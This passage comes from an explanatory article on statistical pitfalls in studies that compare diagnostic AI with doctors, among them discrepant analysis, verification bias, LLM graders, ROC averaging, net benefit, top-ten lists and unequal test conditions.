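Most of the change came from dropping the 23 uncertain images, so it doesn't show that wrong labels had created the benefit. On the remaining 27, the benefit was small and not significant with the original labels too. On the uncertain images, seeing the AI's answer moved students towards the repository's label 116 times and away from it 26 times. Keeping all 50 images is a better test of relabelling. The benefit almost vanished when the researchers counted the uncertain images as healthy, and it was small and not significant when they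 counted them as diseased.

The AI agreed with the repository on 61% of the images where the panel disagreed with the original label, and on 82% of the rest, so it showed no special tendency to repeat the repository's mistakes. The panel's own grades were also uncertain, because its members agreed only slightly before discussion (a kappa of 0.18 on the five-grade scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Baltay and colleagues could not show which expert standard was right, so they conclude only that the result was unstable between the two. This does not establish that AI help doesn't work, and the study tested teenagers, not doctors.

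### When the test result feeds into the reference

A diagnostic method has an advantage if its own answer helps determine the correct one, a problem called incorporation bias. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of a study of scans for blocked shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeons' decision to operate, and the surgeons had looked at those scans before deciding.

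The treating doctors benefit in the same way when their own diagnoses are the reference standard, but this fault can also favour the AI. As more doctors consult AI on the wards, its suggestions will influence the diagnoses in hospital records, and a later study that uses those records may mark a similar model correct for repeating those suggestions. The same problem arises when an expert panel sets the reference standard by editing an AI's draft.

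A milder version of this problem occurs when the people applying the reference standard know the test's result, even though the test isn't part of the standard. A pathologist who knows that the AI flagged a slide may search it longer and find a small tumour they would otherwise have missed. The tumour may be real, but the pathologist did not search the unflagged slides as thoroughly.

### Re-examining only the disagreements

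Researchers who suspect that their reference standard contains mistakes may ask a senior expert to review the cases where it disagrees with the AI. This seems a sensible use of an expert's time, but it produces biased accuracy figures. Laboratory researchers know the practice as discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which the US regulator wrote for makers of medical tests, explains the problem with an example of 220 people who take a new test and an older, imperfect one:

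| New test | Older test | People | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The two tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9%. If the researchers apply a perfect test to the nine disagreements and correct the older test's results wherever it was wrong, agreement rises to 219 out of 220, or 99.5%, because the new test was right in eight of the nine. The new test's sensitivity now appears to be 45 out of 46, or 98%, but its true sensitivity is 44 out of 51, or 86%, because both tests missed six ill people whom nobody re-examined.

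Re-examining only the disagreements can raise the agreement but never lower it. The FDA notes that even a coin flip would raise it. In this example, flipping a coin for each of the nine disagreements would raise the agreement to about 98% on average. The effect also appears in real studies. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay* evaluated a test for two bacteria that cause pneumonia and used a third test to settle disagreements. For one of the bacteria, the reported sensitivity rose from 91% to 100% and the specificity from 96% to 100%.

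An AI team does the same thing when it reviews only the questions its model was marked wrong on, corrects the mistakes it finds in the answer key, and reports the higher score. Even if every correction is right, the new score is likely to be too high, because the team has not looked for questions where the model and the key made the same mistake.

The VALID study of hospital inpatients in Johannesburg shows how this can affect one claim in a paper more than another. According to *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, two specialists reviewed each of the 300 cases separately, then agreed on a diagnosis before they saw the ward's or a model's. A jury of three language models then scored how well each answer matched the specialists' diagnosis, from 1 to 5. All ten models did better than the ward, averaging 2.87 to 3.35 against 2.50. The researchers had chosen 161 of the cases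 because the models and the ward disagreed, but the result also held on the other 139, which they had drawn largely at random. On those, the models averaged 2.95 to 3.43 and the ward 2.63.

The paper also argues that the models outperformed the expert panels. The two most senior panels reviewed the 20 cases where the models disagreed most with the original panel, with both sides' diagnoses available. Measured against the senior panels' answers, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panel, which averaged 2.57. The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 3.29.

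This second claim rests on discrepant analysis. The team picked for review the cases where the original panel was most likely to be wrong, and nobody rechecked the other 280, where the models and the panel may sometimes have made the same mistake. The result is decent evidence that the original panel made some errors and that the main scores therefore understate the models somewhat, but it does not show that the models generally diagnose better than specialists. The researchers call the comparison only indicative because of how they chose the cases, yet they also call it strong additional evidence for the best models, which seems too generous.

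Reviewing disagreements is still a good way to find faults in a study. Through its tie-breaker cases, the VALID team discovered that it had given the models radiology reports as images too small to read, and it reran every case. To estimate accuracy fairly, researchers can check all the disagreements plus a random sample of the agreements, then scale up the results from that sample. In the FDA's example, this would give them a chance to find the seven people both tests misclassified.

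### Checking mainly the positives

Verification bias is common in studies that draw on ordinary medical care, where doctors order the definitive test mostly after a worrying result. Suppose 1,000 people take a test and 100 test positive. All 100 have a biopsy, and 80 turn out to be ill. Of the 900 who test negative, 90 chosen at random have a biopsy, and 9 of them are ill.

If the researchers count only the people who had biopsies, they find 89 ill people. Of these, 80 tested positive, so the sensitivity is 90%. Of the 101 well people, 81 tested negative, so the specificity is 80%. These figures include everyone who tested positive but only a tenth of those who tested negative.

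Begg and Greenes devised a correction that extends the results from the sampled negatives to all the negatives. If 9 of the 90 sampled negatives were ill, then about 90 of all 900 probably were, and 810 were well. The test therefore detected 80 of about 170 ill people, a sensitivity of 47%. Its specificity is 810 out of 830, or 98%. The test misses more than half of the disease and rarely raises a false alarm, although before the correction it had seemed good at finding disease and mediocre at ruling it out in healthy people.

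Corrections this large occur in practice. Pavlou and colleagues report a study of heart scans in which the correction lowered sensitivity from 98% to 65% and raised specificity from 13% to 67%. Only 13% of the 14,273 patients later had the definitive examination, an X-ray of the heart's arteries.

The correction depends heavily on a few patients. In the worked example, finding 9 ill people out of 90 is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 18% among the negatives, which puts the corrected sensitivity between 33% and 62%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a study of self-collected swabs for cervical disease that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. That study found no ill people among the negatives it checked, and finding one would have lowered the figure to 70%. Cronin and Vickers also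 simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which only a tenth had the definitive test. The corrected estimates were about as imprecise as those from a study of 100 people who all had the test.

The method also assumes that only the test result influenced who was checked. If doctors chose the 90 negatives because of worrying symptoms, a larger share of them will be ill than of the other 810, and the correction will overestimate how many ill people the test missed.

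In a comparison with experts, the direction of the bias depends on whose suspicion led to the biopsy. In hospital archives, it was usually the doctors' suspicion. A cancer they missed may never have been biopsied, so it counts as a healthy case. The doctors are then scored as correct, and an AI that flags the cancer is scored as raising a false alarm. If researchers instead biopsy only the cases the AI flags, the AI's sensitivity looks too high. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the Begg and Greenes method to studies in which several tests decide who is checked, as when either an AI or a doctor can order a biopsy.

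Some studies avoid leaving people out by giving those who test negative an easier reference standard, such as a year of follow-up. In a well-known study of lung scans for blood clots, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, and 57 of them had the definitive X-ray of the lung arteries. The other 74 showed no sign of a clot during a year of follow-up. The scans were right for 91% of the patients who had the X-ray, and for 96% of all 131 if the other 74 are counted as clot-free. The true figure probably lies between the two, because follow-up can miss small clots that cause no trouble.

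### Language models as graders

Even when the reference diagnosis is correct, a grader must decide whether each free-text answer from an expert or an AI matches it. The VALID team needed more than 10,000 scores, far too many for its specialists, so it used language models as graders, as Microsoft did in its diagnostic study. Coding benchmarks grade solutions with automated tests, which can also reject correct ones.

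Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat the grader as another imperfect diagnostic test. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. In their example, these are 90% and 70%. If a system answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, the grader accepts 45 of the correct answers and 15 of the wrong ones, so the system scores 60%. A system with a true accuracy of 90% scores 84%. This grader overstates the accuracy of any system below 75% and understates that of any system above it, and it shrinks the 40-point gap between the two example systems to 24 points.

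Researchers can undo this if they know how accurate the grader is:

true accuracy = (reported accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first system, this is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 0.30/0.60, which gives the correct 50%. To estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, people must mark a sample of the answers themselves. Lee and colleagues calculate that, in one typical case, about 200 answers can be enough to narrow the estimate of true accuracy to a range of 10 percentage points.

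The correction can fail when the grader is better at judging one contender's answers than the other's. Suppose an AI and a group of doctors both answer 70% of cases correctly. The AI writes long, confident answers, and the grader accepts 95% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The doctors write short notes, and the grader accepts 85% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The AI then scores 75.5% and the doctors 62.5%. A correction based only on the AI's answers would not remove this gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a failure in a comparison of two language models on exam questions. Applying one model's correction to both made the less accurate model appear clearly better. The remedy is to have people check a sample of answers from each contender, including the humans.

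A grader that misses most errors can make a system look almost faultless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked AI agents handling transactions and found only about a fifth of their defects. In one part of the evaluation it reported no defects, and no correction can recover the true number from zero.

AI graders may also score their own answers too highly. *ClinDEF* (2025), a test of clinical reasoning, guarded against this by choosing graders that were not among the models it tested. All three of VALID's jurors were among the models tested, but the VALID team checked and found that none systematically favoured its own diagnoses.

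Human graders are not perfect either. The VALID jury was about one point stricter than the specialists on the five-point scale, but its rankings of the diagnoses matched theirs better than a second human panel's did, with a correlation of 0.68 against 0.40, though the human figure came from only 30 cases. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) compared graders that checked whether summaries of patients' records contained the right facts. A jury of ten language models agreed with the majority of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. Given the margin of error, the jury may have been no better than the single physician, but it was unlikely to be much worse. For a well-defined task like this one, a tested jury of models is a reasonable substitute for a single physician.

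### When there is no certain answer

Many conditions have no definitive test, so some studies will always depend on expert opinion. An independent, blinded panel is usually the best choice, and its members should reach their own diagnoses before discussing the case. The FDA recommends that test makers set the panel's criteria without reference to the new test's results, ideally before collecting any samples. Blinding prevents the AI's and the human experts' answers from influencing the panel, but it doesn't correct mistakes that experts tend to share, and a panel that works from incomplete records can't consider information that was never recorded. VALID's panel cost about $40 per case, which helps explain why the team reviewed 300 of its 539 cases.

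Studies should also report how often the panel's members agreed before they discussed the cases. If agreement was low, even a perfect AI or human expert might score poorly, and small differences in score may mean little. High agreement is less informative because people with the same training can make the same mistakes. Kappa, a statistic that measures agreement beyond chance, also depends on how common the condition is, so comparing its value between studies is risky.

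Statisticians sometimes estimate accuracy without a reference standard. A latent class model treats the true diagnosis as unknown and estimates it from the pattern of agreement among several tests. The simplest version assumes that the tests' errors are unrelated. That is a poor assumption for two AI systems trained on the same labels, because the model may treat their shared errors as correct and a doctor who disagrees as wrong. More complex versions allow for related errors, but the FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different estimates of accuracy. The agency recommends reporting results under a range of assumptions.

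Another approach is to accept that experts differ and ask whether the AI's answers fall within their range. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, gave 360 written conversations between a patient and a doctor to seven resident physicians and eight language models. People played the patient in all of the conversations, and a language model played the doctor in half of them. Each physician and model could suggest up to three diagnoses per conversation. The researchers divided the models' average agreement with the physicians by the physicians' average agreement with one another. A score above 1 means a model agreed with the physicians more than they agreed with one another. For the first diagnosis, DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.15 and GPT-4o 1.13, while the three weakest models scored 0.88.

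This method avoids treating one physician's opinion as the correct answer, which matters because the researchers found that a model's score could change severalfold depending on which physician's opinion they used. However, a score above 1 does not mean a model is more accurate than the physicians. Suppose that in every case 70% of physicians choose diagnosis A and 30% choose B. Two randomly chosen physicians agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always chooses A agrees with a random physician 70% of the time and scores 1.21, even if B is always correct.

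The scoring also relied on an automated matcher to decide whether two diagnoses were the same. It was right for 98% of the pairs in a test set, but most of those pairs were plainly different, and it missed about a tenth of the real matches. In one published example, pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs, counts as a match for interstitial cystitis, a chronic bladder condition. In at least half of the conversations, the person playing the patient followed a script for a known disease. Scoring the physicians and the models against that disease would have shown which were right more often, at least in those conversations.

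## Why does sensitivity mean little without specificity?

Once researchers have settled the correct answers, they can count the missed cases and false alarms for both the AI and the experts. Sensitivity reflects only the missed cases. A test that calls everybody ill has a sensitivity of 100%, because it misses nobody, but a specificity of zero.

An AI can appear to outperform experts on sensitivity because it calls more images abnormal. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI systems that read images at the bedside or in the field. For one study, which looked for tuberculosis on chest X-rays in Zambia, the review's results table lists the AI as superior to ten radiologists on sensitivity, by 87% to 76%. The table also shows that the AI had lower specificity, at 70% compared with 82% for the radiologists. The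 study had 192 people with tuberculosis and 1,635 without it, so the AI found about 21 more cases than the average radiologist and raised about 196 more false alarms. The diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity, was about 16 for the AI and 14 for the radiologists, so the AI was only slightly better at distinguishing people with tuberculosis from those without it.

### Thresholds and the ROC curve

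Most AI systems that read images produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more ill people but also raises more false alarms. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–based Automatic Detection Algorithm* (2018) gives results for one tuberculosis system at two thresholds. The researchers fixed both thresholds on their own data, then tested the system on six outside sets of X-rays. At the lower threshold, sensitivity ranged from 94.3% to 100% and specificity from 91.1% to 100%. At the higher one, sensitivity fell to 84.1–99.0%, while specificity rose to at least 99.1%.

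A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. It starts where the test flags nobody and ends where it flags everybody. A useless test follows the diagonal between those two points, because it flags the same share of ill and healthy people. The curve of a good test bows well above the diagonal. Changing the threshold only moves a test along its curve, so a claim that one test is more accurate than another needs evidence that the first test's curve is higher.

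A doctor who answers yes or no gives a single point on the graph rather than a curve. The fair comparison is to plot each doctor's point on the same graph as the AI's curve and read off the AI's sensitivity at that doctor's specificity. If the curve passes above the point, the AI could have found more cases than the doctor with the same rate of false alarms.

Researchers can also match sensitivity and compare specificity. *Using artificial intelligence to read chest radiographs for tuberculosis detection* (2019) compared three commercial systems with four groups of human readers this way. A senior radiologist in Nepal had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 48%. At almost the same sensitivity, the systems had specificities of 60%, 65% and 69%. Two of the systems had significantly higher specificity than all four human groups, and the third beat three of them. This is much better evidence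 for AI than higher sensitivity alone, because the systems raised fewer false alarms without missing more cases.

The Zambian study, *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* (Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues, 2024), also addressed the need for matching. It used a high-sensitivity threshold and an exploratory one designed to resemble the radiologists' performance. The review's table includes only one pair of figures for the AI.

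### Why averaging the doctors favours the AI

Averaging several doctors' sensitivities and specificities can understate their ability, because ROC curves bow outwards and the midpoint between two points on a curve lies below it. Suppose one radiologist is cautious about calling disease, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, and another calls it readily, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. Their average is 82.5% on both measures. On the usual bell-shaped model of test scores, an AI with exactly the radiologists' ability would have a sensitivity of about 89% at a specificity of 82.5%, so it would seem to beat the average radiologist by more than six percentage points.

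Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing AI with humans used such averages. They propose fitting a summary curve through the doctors' points, as reviewers do when they combine studies of a medical test. When they did this for a well-known skin cancer study by Esteva and colleagues, the area under the dermatologists' curve was 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the AI. Only 4 of the 22 dermatologists did worse than the "average dermatologist" on the original graph. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer had to read most of the doctors' results off published figures, and a summary curve extends to thresholds that no doctor used, so it is less certain that the dermatologists outperformed the AI than that the averages are flawed.

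Better methods do not always favour the doctors. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) uses mammograms that radiologists had scored on a fine scale, so it can plot a full curve for a single radiologist without averaging across readers. The AI did substantially better than that radiologist, whose area under the curve was 0.934. When the AI decided the clearest cases and the radiologist decided the rest, the results were better than the radiologist's alone but not better than the AI's alone. Averaging does not explain the AI's advantage here, but one radiologist cannot represent the profession.

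### What the area under the curve hides

The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The area gives weight to thresholds that no clinic would use. Suppose test A gives its highest scores to 60% of ill people but doesn't separate the other 40% from the healthy. Test B gives its lowest scores to 60% of healthy people but doesn't separate the other 40% from the ill. Both have an area of 0.80. Test A can detect 60% of ill people without a false alarm, but it must flag everyone to detect all the rest. Test B can detect every ill person while clearing 60% of healthy people, which makes it far better for ruling disease out.

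The area also depends only on the order of the scores. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the area unchanged, even though doctors would then see almost no risk for a woman at extremely high risk of cancer. They still recommend reporting the area, and reject the common complaint that it is misleading for rare diseases, but they object to treating any particular value as proof that a model is useful.

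Readers need results at a stated threshold, and they need to know whether the researchers chose it before or after seeing the results. Suppose a study includes 20 ill people, and the team sets the threshold at the lowest score among them. The sensitivity in that study is then necessarily 100%. The next ill person has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring lower than all 20, so the expected sensitivity in future patients is about 95%. With five ill people in the study, it would be 83%. Choosing the threshold afterwards favours the AI, because the doctors had to answer without seeing the results. Wadie and colleagues found thresholds chosen afterwards in 6 of their 20 studies.

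In a matched comparison, the team also sets the AI's threshold using the test data, but the doctors' results determine the value, so the team has much less room to choose one that favors the AI. The comparison shows how well the AI separates ill people from healthy ones, but not how the product will perform at its factory setting.

### Ten more cases and 1,485 more false alarms

Suppose a screening programme tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. An AI has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and a doctor has 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

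| | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95 | 5 | 1,980 | 4.6% |
| Doctor | 85 | 15 | 495 | 14.7% |

The AI finds 10 more cases than the doctor and raises 1,485 more false alarms. A press release could truthfully report only that the AI misses a third as many cases as the doctor, and a critic only that it raises four times as many false alarms.

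The AI may not be the better detector. If its ROC curve has the common symmetrical shape, raising its threshold to match the doctor's 95% specificity would lower its sensitivity to 80%. It would then find five fewer cases than the doctor, with the same number of false alarms.

Supporters of the AI can argue that the extra false alarms are worth it because a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan. This is often a good argument, and some programmes choose low specificity for this reason. Wadie and colleagues describe a tuberculosis study with a specificity of only 28%, which they attribute to a decision to maximise sensitivity where the disease was common. But supporters need to say how many false alarms they would accept to find one more cancer, since almost everyone would accept some but not an unlimited number.

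### Net benefit

Net benefit turns that judgement into a number. The formula, which *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* sets out, is:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP is the number of false positives, and n is the number of people tested. The threshold p is the lowest risk of disease at which one would act, for example by ordering a biopsy.

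The weight p/(1 − p) comes from the risk p at which someone is undecided about acting. Suppose acting brings a benefit B if the person is ill and a harm H if not. The expected benefit is then p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. Someone who is undecided considers these equal, so H/B = p/(1 − p). A person who would have a biopsy at a 10% risk but not at 9% treats an unnecessary biopsy as one ninth as bad as a missed cancer.

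In the screening example, the AI has the higher net benefit only if its 10 extra cases outweigh its 1,485 extra false alarms:

10 > 1,485 × p/(1 − p)

This holds when p is below 10/1,495, or about 0.67%. One would have to be willing to act on a risk of less than 1 in 149. Repeating the calculation for the other options, including flagging everyone and flagging nobody, gives the best choice at each value of p:

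| Lowest risk at which one would act | False alarms accepted per extra case found | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06% | More than 1,584 | Flag everyone |
| 0.06% to 0.67% | 149 to 1,584 | AI |
| 0.67% to 14.7% | 6 to 148 | Doctor |
| Above 14.7% | Fewer than 6 | Flag nobody |

Someone who considers a missed case 200 times as bad as a false alarm would act once the risk of disease reached 0.5% and should choose the AI. Someone who considers it 50 times as bad would act at about 2% and should choose the doctor. They agree that a missed case is worse, and can now see that they disagree about how much worse. At risk thresholds above 4.6%, the AI's net benefit is negative, so using it would be worse than not screening at all.

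A reasonable p depends on what follows a positive result. If the next step is a cheap and harmless second test, a p below 0.67% might be sensible. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a case where the next step is surgery, using a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant to help surgeons choose between conservative and more extensive operations. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, which means accepting between 19 and 1.5 unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a cancer. At 10%, the model had 414 true positives and 164 false positives among 894 women, a net benefit of 0.44. Extensive surgery for every woman would have scored 0.43, because nearly half of the tumours were malignant. The model's area under the curve was 0.91, which many readers would call excellent, but at this threshold it was only slightly better than operating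 extensively on everyone.

Net benefit treats all detected cases as equally valuable, so it would overstate the AI's benefit if the ten extra tumours were slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. Like the positive predictive value, it also depends on prevalence, so results from a study with equal numbers of ill and healthy people need reweighting to real-world prevalence before net benefit is calculated.

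### Top-ten lists

Language models that suggest diagnoses usually produce a ranked list. Researchers often score it by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the right answer appears among the first k entries. This is a form of sensitivity that doesn't penalize false alarms. An extra entry can turn a miss into a hit, and with no limit on length, a list of every known disease would score 100%. In a hospital, however, a wrong entry might lead to an unnecessary scan.

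McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested Google's AMIE model on 302 difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty general physicians first answered without help, then again with either the model or internet search and reference works. AMIE was built on PaLM 2, which is several generations old, so the study is useful mainly as an example of the scoring.

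| | Right diagnosis listed first | Right diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |
| Physicians without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Physicians with search | 24.3% | 44.4% |
| Physicians with the model | 25.2% | 51.7% |

Later summaries can leave out the conditions the physicians worked under. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, labels the 44.4% "Human", though the figure is for physicians who could search. The model's lead over physicians working without help was considerably larger.

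The model and the physicians wrote lists of different lengths. The prompt asked the model for at least ten diagnoses, while the physicians had to give at least three and averaged 6.4 without help. To check whether this mattered, McDuff and colleagues limited the model in each case to the number of diagnoses the physician had given, and report that it scored 59.4%. Shortening a list cannot add a correct answer, so this figure and the 59.1% can't come from the same lists scored in the same way, and the check is not very informative. The first column is better evidence because it compares one guess each. The model still led the physicians without help by 13 points, so longer lists cannot explain its whole advantage. Specialists also rated its lists as more appropriate than the physicians', which suggests it did not pad them with nonsense.

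List length can differ much more than this. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues, 2024) used 75 cases from the same hospital's published records. GPT-3.5 averaged 30 diagnoses per case, GPT-4 about 15 and the expert discussants about 17. Scoring the full lists would have given GPT-3.5 nearly twice as many guesses as the experts. The first three entries included the right diagnosis in 42% of cases for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-3.5. Limiting every list to the same small number of entries reduces the problem, but doctors may still use their entries differently from a model, since an emergency doctor may list an unlikely but dangerous disease to rule it out.

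As with exam questions, researchers cannot calculate an overall specificity from the 302 puzzles, because every patient had a serious illness with a confirmed diagnosis and there was no healthy group. They could calculate specificity for one named disease, such as how often the model leaves lymphoma off its list when the patient has something else. But that would only show how the model handles other puzzling illnesses, not how it handles the many people whose headache or tiredness will pass on its own. A model that suggested a rare disease for all of those people could still have scored 59.1% on the puzzles.

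### Which results reach the reader

Even a study that measured everything can mislead if researchers report only the favourable findings. They can choose the measure, the threshold or the group of patients after seeing the results. Suppose an AI and a group of doctors are equally good, and a team compares them in 20 separate subgroups at the usual 5% significance level. There is about a 40% chance that at least one subgroup will show a significant lead for the AI. A team hoping to show the AI failing would have the same chance of finding a significant lead for the doctors.

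Papers on medical imaging AI often omit the figures needed to judge their claims. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI*, examined papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image analysis. Of the papers on classifying images, 35.0% reported sensitivity and 16.3% reported specificity, so more than half of those that reported sensitivity left out specificity. At most 12% gave a confidence interval. More than 80% of papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The typical lead was one percentage point on a test set of 500 images, and the researchers calculate that confirming such a lead would take at least eight times as many images. These papers compared AI methods with one another, not with doctors, and reporting practices differ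 between technical conferences and medical journals.

Reporting was better in Wadie and colleagues' clinical studies. Eighteen of the 20 reported sensitivity and 17 reported specificity, but only 12 gave a confidence interval for specificity. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a 2026 review of AI in joint replacement, describes a count in which fewer than one in five abstracts gave confidence intervals, with no improvement over time. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* (2025) found that many studies gave too few figures for its reviewers to reconstruct a two-by-two table. Readers cannot make any of the comparisons above when the figures are missing, although an omission does not prove that the missing figure was bad.

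There is also evidence that researchers adjust their analyses until the result looks good. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, collected 306,888 values of the area under the curve from medical abstracts. Without such adjustments, the values should form a smooth distribution, but there were too many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below. Textbooks and papers often give these as the thresholds for a "good" or "excellent" model. Journals that reject unimpressive results could produce part of this pattern. However, it also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative results, so researchers probably caused much of it by trying many versions of a model or reporting only the best. The abstracts covered prediction models of all kinds, not only AI.

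Papers can also describe their findings more strongly than the data support. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 62 papers on predicting the course of cancer. The reviewers judged that 56% used overly strong words, and in about a quarter the results did not match the analyses described in the methods. One team planned five algorithms but reported two. None of the 62 papers made a protocol available, so readers could not check what the researchers had originally planned.

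Reviews can repeat the problem. In a table, Wadie and colleagues call an AI that read breast ultrasound "noninferior" to radiologists, citing areas under the curve of 0.95 and 0.98 and a p-value of 0.10. That p-value does not show that the AI was as good. At the reported threshold, the AI missed 3 of 56 cancers and raised 148 false alarms, while the radiologists missed none and raised 90 false alarms.

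Unpublished studies are the hardest to allow for. If teams whose AI loses to the doctors tend not to publish, the published average will favour AI even if every published study is sound. Wadie and colleagues found that studies with fewer than 200 patients reported sensitivities from 85.7% to 100%, while those with more than 1,000 ranged from 62.5% to 98%. We would expect this if small studies were published mainly when their results were good, though the small studies also covered different diseases. *The performance of tests of publication bias and other sample size effects* (2005) used simulations to show that the standard statistical tests for publication bias often raise false alarms when applied to diagnostic accuracy studies. A better-suited test avoids this, but when accuracy varies a lot between studies, as it does in research on medical AI, all such tests will usually miss real publication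 bias.

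## Were the AI and the human experts tested on equal terms?

A study can report every result and still compare the AI and the experts unfairly. The experts' score depends on who they were, how long they had and what they could look up. The AI's score depends on its version, settings and instructions, and on whether the test cases were in its training data. If these conditions favour one side, they account for part of the gap in scores.

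### What can hold the people back

The "doctors" in a headline are often general physicians, and the cases are often ones that specialists would normally handle. A general physician who suspected a rare rheumatic disease would normally refer the patient to a rheumatologist, so a test that requires an immediate diagnosis measures something the physician rarely has to do alone. Outperforming general physicians matters where no specialist is available, but it does not show that AI outperforms specialists.

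Doctors also look things up and ask colleagues. In McDuff and colleagues' study, search and reference works raised the physicians' top-ten accuracy by about 11 points. The ALLIANCE trial, which tested 82 physicians on complex rheumatology cases, found a similar effect. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians with conventional search tools ranked the right diagnosis first in 23.3% of cases before using the tools and 35.0% afterwards. If doctors can't look anything up, as in Microsoft's study, an AI that beats them by ten points might have no lead over the same doctors at work.

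Giving both sides identical information can be unfair too. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI for Routine Radiology* withheld patients' complaints and medical histories from radiologists to put them on equal terms with the AI. This is a reasonable test of who reads an isolated image better, but it probably understates how well radiologists do in a hospital, where they usually know why the patient came. The practice predates current AI systems. In 37 of the 51 reader studies in a 2014 review, *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, the readers had no clinical information about the patients.

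Volunteers may try less hard than they would with a real patient, especially if researchers pay them for finishing rather than for being right. But a volunteer with an interesting case, a quiet room and no interruptions may do better than a tired doctor on a night shift. Researchers can also handicap the AI by using an old model or a careless prompt, or by giving it unreadable images, as the VALID team did before rerunning its cases.

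### AMIE and 20 primary care physicians

An unfamiliar way of working may also handicap the physicians. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's AMIE with 20 primary care physicians in consultations by text chat. Actors played 159 patients. Each patient consulted AMIE and one physician in random order, for at most 20 minutes each, without knowing which was which. AMIE and the physicians then gave ranked lists of three to ten diagnoses, which specialists judged.

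AMIE put the right diagnosis first significantly more often than the physicians did. Its list also included the right diagnosis more often whether the top two or as many as the top ten entries were counted, although the physicians again gave shorter lists, averaging 5.4 diagnoses. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors on 25 of 26.

The physicians had two practice sessions with the chat interface, while AMIE had trained on thousands of simulated text consultations. However, the interface does not seem to have caused AMIE's lead in diagnosis. AMIE was about as accurate working from transcripts of the physicians' consultations as from its own, and more accurate than the physicians in both cases. The physicians had therefore asked good enough questions but interpreted the answers less accurately. Typing may still have left them less time to think. The interface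 more likely explains some of AMIE's higher ratings for empathy, because AMIE wrote much longer replies and the physicians couldn't use their voices or faces.

The choice of cases is a more serious limit. Only ten of the scenarios involved patients with no new worrying diagnosis, whereas much of primary care consists of ruling disease out. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often AMIE would alarm healthy people. Like McDuff and colleagues' study of AMIE, this one is now mainly of historical interest because the underlying model is so old. The follow-up study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, extended the design to three visits about two days apart but kept the text chat.

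### Fifty physicians and GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use conventional resources such as Google and UpToDate, a medical reference work. Each physician had an hour to complete up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better with GPT-4. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

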